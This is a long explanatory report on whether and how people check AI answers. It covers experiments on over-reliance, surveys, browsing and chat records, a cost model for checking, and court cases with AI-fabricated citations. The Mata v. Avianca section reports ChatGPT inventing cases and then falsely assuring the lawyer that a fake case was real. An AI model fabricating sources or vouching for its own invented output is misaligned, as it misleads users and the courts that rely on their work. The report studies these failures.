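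Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Some had an optional chatbot, which hidden instructions made right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who worked alone. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across the three experiments, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Ars Technica figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

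Following the chatbot could still be a reasonable strategy. With gains of 25 points when it was right and losses of 15 when it was wrong, access to it would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. An assistant that was right on 90% of such questions would add about 21 points. But the remaining errors come with extra confidence, so users are less likely to find them later.

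In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. They still failed to reject more than half of it, even though they could have checked it by thinking.

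Participants received the bonus and the feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped. This matters because employers can reward accuracy, but they can rarely tell workers within seconds whether an answer was right. Feedback may have worked mainly by showing participants that this particular chatbot was unreliable. Bonuses without feedback have worked less well. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for correct answers, and people still followed much of the wrong advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance even when the advice was wrong and the experiment rewarded accuracy.

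### Time, annoyance and lost right answers

The table gives a rough estimate by applying the results from Irons and colleagues to 1,000 extracted details, of which 100 are wrong. The estimate holds only if people behave the same way when errors are rarer than in the experiment, which is doubtful.

| Material | Time | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 12.7 hours | 26 | 82 |
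| Three passages | 9.2 hours | 19 | 143 |
| AI explanation | 7.1 hours | 60 | 17 |

Replacing the AI explanation with passages takes about two more hours and catches about 40 more errors, or roughly three minutes per error. But people also reject about 125 more correct answers. If reviewing and restoring each of those takes a minute, the total doubles to about six minutes per error caught. That is worth the time for a database of drug trials, but probably not for a list of holiday ideas.

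Opening links was a slower way to catch errors in Kim and colleagues' experiment. People who opened one spent about a minute longer on the question. If the differences between people who opened links and people who didn't came entirely from reading the sources, opening links for all 1,000 answers would take about 17 hours and catch about 13 more of the 100 errors, or around 80 minutes per error. It would also keep people from rejecting about 62 right answers. If uncertainty marks directed users to 200 answers that included 70 of the wrong ones, the time would fall to about 23 minutes per error.

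The extra work depends on the design as well as on how much people check. In the MIT and Accenture experiment, marks in all three colours added 43% to the time for the first profile and 61% for the second. Marks for errors and omissions alone did not add a statistically significant amount of time, and people found at least as many omissions.

Participants in Bo and colleagues' study rated all three modified versions of the advice less helpful than the plain one, and those who saw marked words also rated the advice less accurate. A company choosing by customer satisfaction would have picked the plain advice, even though it led people to follow more wrong answers on the logic questions than any other version did. Among Accenture's professionals, the marks had no significant effect on trust in AI tools or willingness to use them. However, those who had seen the marks were no more likely than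 the control group to say they knew which errors to look for, so any benefit may disappear once the marks are removed.

Organizations can limit these drawbacks by reserving the extra steps for work where an error would do serious harm. Accenture does this with its own AI projects, according to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. Project owners answer four questions about risk before they start, and only projects flagged as higher risk get additional oversight.

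## Surveys and usage records on whether users check

People in an experiment know they are being studied and have little else to do, whereas in ordinary use, checking takes time from the next task. To use the formula for surviving errors, *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*), we need a realistic value for *c*, the chance that the user checks a wrong answer. Surveys ask people what they do, while usage records show some of what they did. Their results can differ widely, in large part because they count different things. In one survey, three quarters of respondents said they check AI output at least sometimes. In one set of browsing records, people opened a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary.

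### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Some of the researchers work for Google, which makes AI products, and the others for the Ad Council Research Institute. They asked respondents to say in their own words whether, why and how they check AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they "always" check and 28% who gave a general yes. Another 24% said they check rarely or never.

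Many of those who checked said they knew AI makes mistakes or that they didn't trust it. One had received references to works that did not exist. Others were responsible for the result at work or feared looking stupid when someone else read it, and one worked at a company that required checking every response. A quarter of respondents compared results with other sources, often through a search engine, and a few asked a second AI.

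About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who do this could skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot. For example, an invented date might not raise suspicion if it looks reasonable.

Many people who didn't check AI's answers used it for entertainment or other tasks where a mistake hardly mattered. Some trusted it, including one who reasoned that it had access to the entire internet. Others had checked at first but stopped after a long run of good answers. Some felt that checking defeated the purpose of using AI. One used it "to be quick" and called checking "an extra step".

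Survey respondents also marked the phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" got about four favourable marks for every unfavourable one, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Some respondents wanted to know how to check quickly, but neither phrase includes instructions for this. These marks show preferences, not that the more popular phrase would lead to more checking.

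People in a smaller European survey described themselves as more careful. In Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% said they always verify AI output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The researchers surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025, and 187 of them used AI. They recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so the participants may have known more about AI than most people. Some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted that they accepted AI summaries without checking them.

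Ryser and colleagues cite two 2025 surveys that found much less checking. In a global study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it. EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI content, and only 27% in Germany. KPMG and EY are consulting firms that sell advice on managing AI, so they benefit if employers worry about unchecked output.

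The 66% figure is consistent with the 75% in Kelley and colleagues' survey. An employee who checks nine answers in ten and uses the tenth unchecked has relied on unevaluated output and also checks at least sometimes. A survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025) helps explain how one person can do both. According to Kelley and colleagues, the workers reported checking AI output against its cited sources or independent ones, but also said that a lack of time limited how critically they could think.

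### How the question changes the figure

Many other surveys come from companies whose products address the problem they describe. O'Reilly, which sells training, commissioned the survey of UK workers in TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*, and an O'Reilly executive recommends more training. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* covers a survey by GWI, a market research company whose chief executive says AI decisions need evidence from real people. Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators, found that few engineers fully trust AI results, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026). AlphaSense, which sells AI research tools to businesses and investors, reports in *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026) that buyers now want accuracy most.

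A sponsor's interest can affect which question it asks and which answer it publicises, even if its figures are accurate. The table adds two surveys, one from Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* and one by Clear Spark Digital that the Miami Herald reported.

| Source | What people reported | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onrec | Spending at least some time each week on checks | 99% | 1,000 business decision-makers |
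| Allwork.Space | Verifying results before relying on them | Nearly 90% | Over 400 engineers and students, February 2026 |
| AlphaSense | Verifying "always or often" | 79% | AI users in business, 2026 |
| Kelley and colleagues | Checking at least sometimes | 75% | US public, May 2025 |
| Ryser and colleagues | Always verifying | 38% | 187 AI users, winter 2024–25 |
| ITPro | Verifying "most of the time" | 29% | UK business leaders, autumn 2026 |
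| TechRadar | Verifying before proceeding | 24% | 2,000 UK workers, autumn 2026 |
| Miami Herald | Always verifying | 17% | Over 2,000 Americans |
| Kelley and colleagues | "Always" checking | 13% | US public, May 2025 |

Kelley and colleagues' survey appears twice because the same answers support both "three quarters of people check" and "only about one in eight always checks". The 99% figure includes anyone who does some checking each week, and Onrec's examples of checking range from a quick glance to ignoring the output. The respondents also differ. An engineer who has to sign off a calculation has more reason to check than someone who wants a film recommendation.

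The answer options can also affect the result. In the GWI survey, 29% of leaders said they verify most of the time, 31% said they check only occasionally and 36% said they cross-check with a different AI tool. These shares add up to 96%, so respondents may have had to choose one option. If so, the 29% excludes leaders who chose the cross-checking option, even if they check every answer that way.

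People also disagree about what counts as verification. In June 2026, Databox, which sells business analytics software, asked business users what they had done to verify an AI answer and let them name several methods (Databox, 2026).

| What business users called verification | Share |
|---|---|
| Asking a different AI the same question | 37% |
| A rough mental check | 32% |
| Comparing the answer with a number they already trusted | 30% |
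| Asking a colleague to look at it | 29% |
| Working the numbers out again from the source data | 23% |
| Running the same prompt again in the same AI | 15% |
| Going through the AI's reasoning step by step | 15% |
| Nothing they would call verifying | 14% |

By the loosest definition, 86% of these people verified something. Databox, which sells data software and so has an interest in a strict standard, counts only the 23% who went back to the source data. That standard excludes review by a colleague who knows the sales figures and can catch an error without recalculating anything. But the loosest definition includes rerunning the prompt, which only checks the model against itself.

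Some surveys measure attitudes more than actions. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, 86% of AI users said they treat AI output as a starting point, not a final answer. Someone can sincerely believe this and still paste an answer into an e-mail without checking it. Microsoft also sells AI tools for offices, so it has a commercial interest in showing that users are responsible.

The choice of headline also affects how reassuring a survey's results seem. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of over 1,000 employed Americans rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The same result implies that up to 65% review it more often, and that figure could have been the headline instead. The survey came from Resume Now, which has an AI tool for writing CVs.

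Several surveys also asked whether AI had misled people. In the O'Reilly survey, 39% of workers had acted on AI answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. In the GWI survey, 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. In the AlphaSense survey, 62% of respondents had been "burned" by at least one bad output, although 79% of AI users claimed to verify always or often. These figures leave out undiscovered errors and count each person only once, however often AI misled them.

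### What browsing records show

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants agreed to install tracking software and made 91,121 visits to Google search pages that month. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, a summary by Google's AI at the top of the results.

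| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | About 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences in ordinary clicks and ended sessions remained after the researchers accounted for query length, query form and each person's habits. They don't prove that the summaries caused people to click less, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others.

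The 1% figure probably understates checking. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, and a phone may show no sources until the user asks for more. Someone who doubted the summary could also have opened an ordinary result or searched again. But counting every click on an ordinary result as a check would raise the figure to only about 9% of visits. It is also uncertain which pages had a summary, because the researchers collected the search pages in April and Google may have shown something different in March.

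The study didn't test whether the summaries were accurate, so few clicks don't necessarily mean that many people accepted false ones. Many searches also concern matters too minor to justify opening a source.

People whose task was to judge an AI's accuracy also made little use of its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 undergraduates questions to ask nine AI assistants and told them to evaluate the accuracy of the answers, but didn't mention references. The rates at which students hovered over references, which often opens a preview, and clicked them were both below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with less accurate references.

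The sample of 12 students is too small to rank the assistants reliably. The paper was published in April 2026 but describes systems from July 2025. It also doesn't specify whether the click rates are percentages of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so clicking 12% of them would mean about one click per answer, which is fairly diligent. If students instead clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they ignored the sources in the other 88%.

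### What conversation records show

Chat records show a different kind of checking, in which the user questions the assistant directly. Biswas and Lin studied one collection of conversations that people shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025, and another of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025 from people who had agreed to share them. An AI model classified each user's reply as accepting, checking or challenging the previous answer. Checking included questions such as "Are you sure?" and requests for a source. Challenging meant disputing the answer or offering a correction.

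Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges in which they responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. This is much higher than the click rate on AI Overviews, but these users were more engaged. The study leaves out answers that received no reply, including the last answer before a user left, which may be the one the user went on to use.

Conversations also varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least about 71% of answers. These sceptical conversations more often involved technical help or searches for information than writing. After users accepted an answer, only 8.2% of their next replies were checks and 10.1% were challenges. After they challenged one, 34.6% of their next replies were also challenges.

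The checks visible in the records are often weak, since asking "Are you sure?" only prompts the model to check its own answer. Asking for a source can be a stronger check, but the records don't show whether users opened links or searched elsewhere. Biswas and Lin also didn't test whether the users' objections were correct.

The answers rarely made checking easy. Software flagged unsourced attributions, such as "research shows", or similar appeals to authority in 31.9% of answers, while only 1.33% contained a written web address. A reviewer agreed with only 67% of a small sample of the flagged phrases, which suggests that the share of answers with such appeals was nearer 21%. The saved conversations may also lack source panels that users saw on screen. The gap could therefore be much smaller than the raw figures suggest, but appeals to authority were still common in answers whose saved text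 contained no links.

Uncertainty wording was only weakly related to checking. After adjustment for topic, length, model and position in the conversation, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.10 times as high for answers with such wording as for answers without it, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.04 times as high. For example, if 10 users checked a plain answer for every 70 who accepted it, about 11 would check a hedged answer for every 70 who accepted it. In technical conversations, users challenged hedged answers less often than plain ones but checked them slightly more often. This fits the idea that users may respond to a hedge with a question instead of an argument.

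These are associations, so a difficult question could have produced both the hedge and the check. The software also counted routine uses of words such as "may", which give the user little information about the risk of error. A specific warning about one doubtful figure might have a larger effect than the average hedge in these records.

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude. The main text dates them to one week in January 2026, but a footnote gives the year as 2025. Claude produced a document, program or other finished item in 12.3% of the conversations. In these, users put more effort into instructions but visibly less into evaluation. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less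 likely to question Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic suggests that a polished result may seem to need no further questions. It also notes that factual precision may matter less for some of these tasks, and that users may check the result outside the chat. For example, running code is a better check than asking Claude whether it works, but only the question appears in the conversation. The drop in visible checking could therefore partly reflect better checks elsewhere.

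The same records suggest that few people ask for uncertainty statements. Users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30% of conversations. Anthropic recommends instructions such as asking Claude what it is uncertain about, but doesn't report how many users asked this.

### Do careful people judge AI answers better?

Surveys would be more useful if people who described themselves as careful also did better when an AI might be wrong. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, a study of 191 adults. Participants completed a 13-item questionnaire about whether they verify AI output, try to understand how AI works and think about the effects of using it. They then judged 12 statements, half of them false, from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an older model.

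Six statements came with a working link to a relevant page. The others had a link to an irrelevant page, a broken link or no link. Participants could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". Afterwards, they reported how many statements they had verified and how.

Each additional point on the questionnaire scale was associated with an increase of 6.9 percentage points in how accurately people judged statements. But the scores explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy and 2% of the variation in how much checking people reported. How careful someone claims to be is therefore a poor guide to how they will do on a particular task.

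The association between self-described care and better judgement was strongest where the chatbot provided no useful source. Lau and colleagues take this as a sign that careful people looked for evidence elsewhere. They may be right, but the study relied on participants' own reports of their checks and didn't record their searches. An "unsure" answer also counted as incorrect, so people who already knew the facts or were more willing to commit to an answer could have scored higher without checking. The experiment therefore doesn't show that checking improved people's judgement.

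### Why reported and recorded checking differ

Surveys usually count people, while records count visits, answers or conversations, so their figures can differ widely even when respondents answer accurately. Suppose that 100 people each receive 50 AI answers in a week. If 75 of them check one answer in ten, they check 375 of the 5,000 answers, or 7.5%. If one check in five involves clicking a cited source, the records will show 75 clicks, or 1.5% of answers. A survey would find that 75% of people check at least sometimes.

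Heavy users also count for more in usage records than in surveys. Someone who asks 500 questions a month fills out a survey once but contributes 500 answers to a chat log. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents had stopped checking as they grew used to AI. If heavy users often do the same, the share of answers checked will be lower than a survey suggests.

Any single usage record also omits many checks. A chat log doesn't include a search in another browser tab, a browsing record doesn't include a call to a colleague, and neither can show a user comparing an answer with what they already know. These gaps matter because Kelley and colleagues' respondents commonly compared answers with other sources, often through a search engine.

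Some people probably overstate how much they check, since checking sounds responsible. Kelley and colleagues asked about AI's mistakes before asking about checking, which may have reminded people what a careful person would answer. Ryser and colleagues' inconsistent participants are more direct evidence. People also misrepresent their use of AI in other ways. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that 32.5% of 2,037 American workers surveyed for the software company WalkMe admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own. That makes inflated claims about checking more plausible but doesn't measure them.

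Some evidence, however, suggests that the wish to look good doesn't strongly inflate people's claims of careful AI use. In a separate sample of 290 people, Lau and colleagues found no relationship between scores on their questionnaire and scores on a standard test of the wish to make a good impression (a correlation of 0.01). If it did strongly inflate those claims, the two scores should have risen together. People's reports could still be inaccurate for other reasons, such as forgetting the answers they accepted without thinking.

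Ryser and colleagues recommend combining survey answers with chat logs, which would help distinguish between these explanations. A good study would ask people how often they check, record their searches as well as their chats, and compare each person's survey answers with those records. It would also need to establish which AI answers were wrong.

None of these figures gives *c* in the formula without that last step, because *c* depends on how often users check wrong answers specifically.

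### When a check is worth the time

Checking everything is not a sensible standard for everyone. For a user who wants to save time, a check is worthwhile when:

**p × L × d > k**

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong answer gets through, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, and *k* is the time, effort or money the check takes, in the same units as *L*.

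Suppose a wrong figure in a report would take 200 minutes to correct later, and a five-minute check finds 80% of errors. If the figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 200 × 0.8 = 8 minutes, which is more than the five it takes. At a 2% chance, it saves only 3.2 minutes and isn't worth the time. The break-even point is about 3.1%.

| Change to the example | Chance of error above which checking pays |
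|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| A quotation cuts the check to one minute | 0.6% |
| The check finds only 30% of errors | 8.3% |
| The user bears only 40 of the 200 minutes lost | 15.6% |
| A wrong answer loses only two minutes | Checking never pays |

Survey respondents' reasons fit this sum fairly well. Those who use AI for entertainment have a small *L*, those who trust it assume a small *p*, and those who complain about the extra step are objecting to *k*. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants described much the same rule, saying they were more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical and when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge.

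A good verification hook makes more checks worthwhile by lowering *k* or raising *d*. Uncertainty statements can help by showing where *p* is high. Suppose that 3 of 100 answers are wrong, with the other figures as in the original example. Checking all 100 takes 500 minutes and saves 480, a net loss of 20 minutes. But suppose the assistant marks 20 answers as doubtful, and these have an 11% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% for the rest. Checking only the marked answers takes 100 minutes and saves 352, a net gain of about four hours.

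The sum is only as accurate as the user's estimate of *p*. People who overestimate an assistant's accuracy will check too little, and participants who judged AI answers to exam questions did overestimate it. The sum also leaves out correct answers that the user wrongly rejects, as does the formula for surviving errors.

A rational user can also check less than other people would want. If a consultant saves five minutes by skipping a check and the client bears most of the loss from a wrong figure, the consultant has little personal reason to check. An employer can change that by requiring a check or by making the person who uses the answer responsible for it.

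Better models can make this problem worse. For example, an assistant's error rate might fall from 5% to 2%, and the user might stop checking because it now takes more time than it saves. In 1,000 answers, checking used to catch 40 of the 50 errors, leaving 10. Without checking, all 20 errors remain. The user's total time spent on checks and corrections still falls from 7,000 minutes to 4,000, but if clients bear the harm from the errors, they now face twice as many as before.

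## Reported failures in courts and consulting

Court rulings on invented citations contain unusually detailed accounts of how confident errors get past the people who should catch them, because a judge can question those people under oath. Usage records can show that someone skipped a check, but rarely why. Letters released by the Australian government offer similar detail about one consulting report.

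### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, but his firm's research service had limited access to federal rulings. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) recounts that Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine.

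ChatGPT's first answer included a caveat that the result depended on the country where the lawsuit was filed. The caveat was misleading because courts generally read the relevant treaty as setting a uniform time limit. When Schwartz asked for case law, ChatGPT invented cases, including judges' names and citations.

A legal citation is a good verification hook because it gives the volume and page where anyone can find the ruling. The citation for one invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, led to a different case. The lawyers still missed or ignored several chances to stop the error:

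1. Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. He read it for style and opened none of the cases, trusting a colleague of more than 25 years.
2. Schwartz searched for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He told the court that he had never imagined ChatGPT could make up a case. It is unclear whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one.
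3. Two weeks after the brief, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither man withdrew the brief.
4. The court ordered copies of the rulings. The lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca swore to an affidavit he had played no part in preparing. The *Varghese* excerpt began with a claim over one man's death and then described another man who had been denied boarding.

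Schwartz's search produced the right warning, but he explained it away. In the formula for surviving errors, *d* therefore has to include whether the user acts on what a check finds.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. This was weak evidence because the same model had invented the case. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first sworn statement suggested that the answer had reassured him before he submitted the cases, which would mean he relied on the model's check of its own output when he needed an outside one. He later said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, when the cases had already been submitted, and that the answer confirmed his suspicions about ChatGPT.

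Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to their client and to the judges named in the fake rulings. He put much of the blame on their conduct after the first warning, and wrote that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem then.

### The Deloitte report

Deloitte Australia had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the system the government uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. It delivered its final report in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in the report, including a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

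Letters from the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a journalist's 22 August list of errors in a report. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. Another citation had a real author, journal and issue, but the wrong title. According to the journalist, the report used this article to support a point about software design, but the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Checking that the author had an article in that issue would not have exposed the misuse.

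The citation errors seem to have entered near the end of the work. In a letter published by the Australian Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The staff had been trained to compare AI output with its sources, and their review caught some errors but not all. An AI tool can change a correct citation while formatting it, so a check done before formatting doesn't show that the final citation is correct. Reviewers may not reopen the sources at that stage because formatting looks like clerical work.

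The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references without disclosing that AI was the cause. It also demanded repayment of the final A$97,587, about 22% of the contract.

Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September, 12 weeks after the date on the original. It fixed the citations and the court summary, and added a note about the use of AI on the code. Its list of changes mentions no such note for the citations. Deloitte maintained that its findings were unaffected, but its own chief risk officer led the review that reached this conclusion.

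### Checking procedures that failed in 2026

In many later court cases, nobody checked the AI output. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon lawsuit over a winery in which three briefs contained 15 invented cases. One of the clients may have helped produce them with AI, and the lawyers did not run any of the cases through a citator, a standard tool for looking up rulings. Cases in which lawyers claimed to have a checking procedure are more informative.

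In *Opinion and Order*, a February 2026 ruling, Judge Failla describes a trademark case in which a defendant's lawyer, Steven Feldman, cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Feldman told the court that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, including one by a citation checker called Paxton AI. He said the automated check had introduced errors, which he mistook for corrections. Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never properly verified them.

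Because the judge doubted Feldman's account, the case provides little evidence of how well AI citation checkers work. In either version, Feldman did not fully check the citations himself, as he admitted. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) notes that, even on his own account, he would have broken the rules by submitting cases without reading them. His next two filings also contained false citations, and the judge entered judgment against his client.

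The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had more formal safeguards. In April 2026, it filed a motion in a New York bankruptcy court with about 42 inaccuracies, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The firm told the judge in a letter, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, that it had policies and training on AI but that nobody had followed the policies for this motion. A separate citation review also missed the errors. It is unclear how thorough that review was, but Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm did not properly review the citations.

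### Who found the errors

| Case | Last check before release | Who reported the errors | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | A read-through for style | Opposing lawyers | 14 days |
| Deloitte report | Staff review of AI output | An academic, through a journalist | 7 weeks |
| Feldman's first brief | AI reviews, by his account | Another defendant's lawyer | 2 days |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | The firm's citation review | Opposing lawyers | 10 days at most |

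In all four cases, somebody outside the organisation found the errors. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up citations. A consulting report usually has no such opponent. The invented books in Deloitte's report were found because a specialist read it closely.

Courts have started to encourage this outside checking. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal described in ABA Journal, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not alerted the court to the fabrications. In Feldman's case, the lawyer who reported the errors received $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

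### The count of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material. It generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. The table combines his figures with earlier totals from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and a later total from Vaquill AI (2026).

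| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in 2025, because it would also have turned up many more cases from earlier years. That is a reasonable point, but a fake citation that nobody noticed in 2023 left no ruling to find later.

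The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026. That would be about 0.6% of the total if people submitted 100,000 AI-assisted filings in that time, and about 0.01% if they submitted five million. The count can also rise while people become more careful. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled and the share with fake citations halved, courts would see 50% more cases.

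The count also leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that nobody caught. Varun Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), that specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates don't measure how many of the tools' errors reached a judge.

Some errors are also easier to prove than others. An analysis by the company LawDistrict, summarised by Legal Reader, found that 53% of 3,609 documented errors were invented citations and 26% were misrepresentations of real cases. Misrepresentations could be more common than this, since someone has to read the ruling to find one.

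### Certification rules

In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against traditional legal sources. Other judges issued similar orders. UNC Law Library reports that one state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

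The main objection is that lawyers already have this duty. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Failla cites an appeals court decision that this requires, at a minimum, reading the cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a similar duty in New York's state courts. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed an AI certificate in 2023 and dropped it in 2024. It could still punish unchecked work without the certificate, and in February 2026 it fined a lawyer $2,500 over an AI-drafted brief she had failed to verify (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2026).

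A certificate could still help by naming the exact step a lawyer must take, since "reasonable inquiry" is vague. It would have been most useful to someone like Schwartz, who said he didn't know that ChatGPT could invent cases. That excuse is much less plausible now. Ott (2026) writes in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* that every lawyer has heard the story.

A signature also doesn't prove that a check took place. LoDuca signed the brief in Mata, declaring under penalty of perjury that its contents were true, without reading any of the cases it cited. In an appeal described by the New York State Bar Association, a lawyer claimed to have checked papers that contained at least 23 invented cases. Certifying a procedure has a similar weakness. A Kansas judge ordered one lawyer to file a certificate describing his firm's procedures for accurate filings, according to Law360's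 *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, but Sullivan & Cromwell's procedures didn't prevent its errors. Rules aimed only at lawyers would also miss many cases, since 60% of the American cases in LawDistrict's analysis involved people representing themselves.

No published study seems to have tested whether certification rules reduce fake citations. The database can't settle the question, because its total depends on how much people use AI and how closely courts check filings. A better test would be to sample random filings from courts with and without a rule, before and after it took effect, and look up every citation. That would also give the missing error rate, at least for invented cases.

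Fines might encourage checking more directly, but their size varies widely. Suppose checking a brief costs $400 of a lawyer's time and always finds invented cases, and every invented case left in a brief leads to a fine. Counting only money, a $2,500 fine makes the check worthwhile only if the brief has more than a 16% chance of containing an invented case. The threshold is 8% for a $5,000 fine, and about 1% for a payment as large as the one in Feldman's case. If courts caught only half the invented cases, each threshold would double. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case lowers the threshold, probably by a lot.

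Courts could also require filings to link each cited ruling to a copy in a recognised legal database. Unlike a certificate, this would make the citations easier for everyone else to check. The copy should be independent, because when the court in Mata ordered the lawyers to produce the rulings, they submitted more text from ChatGPT.
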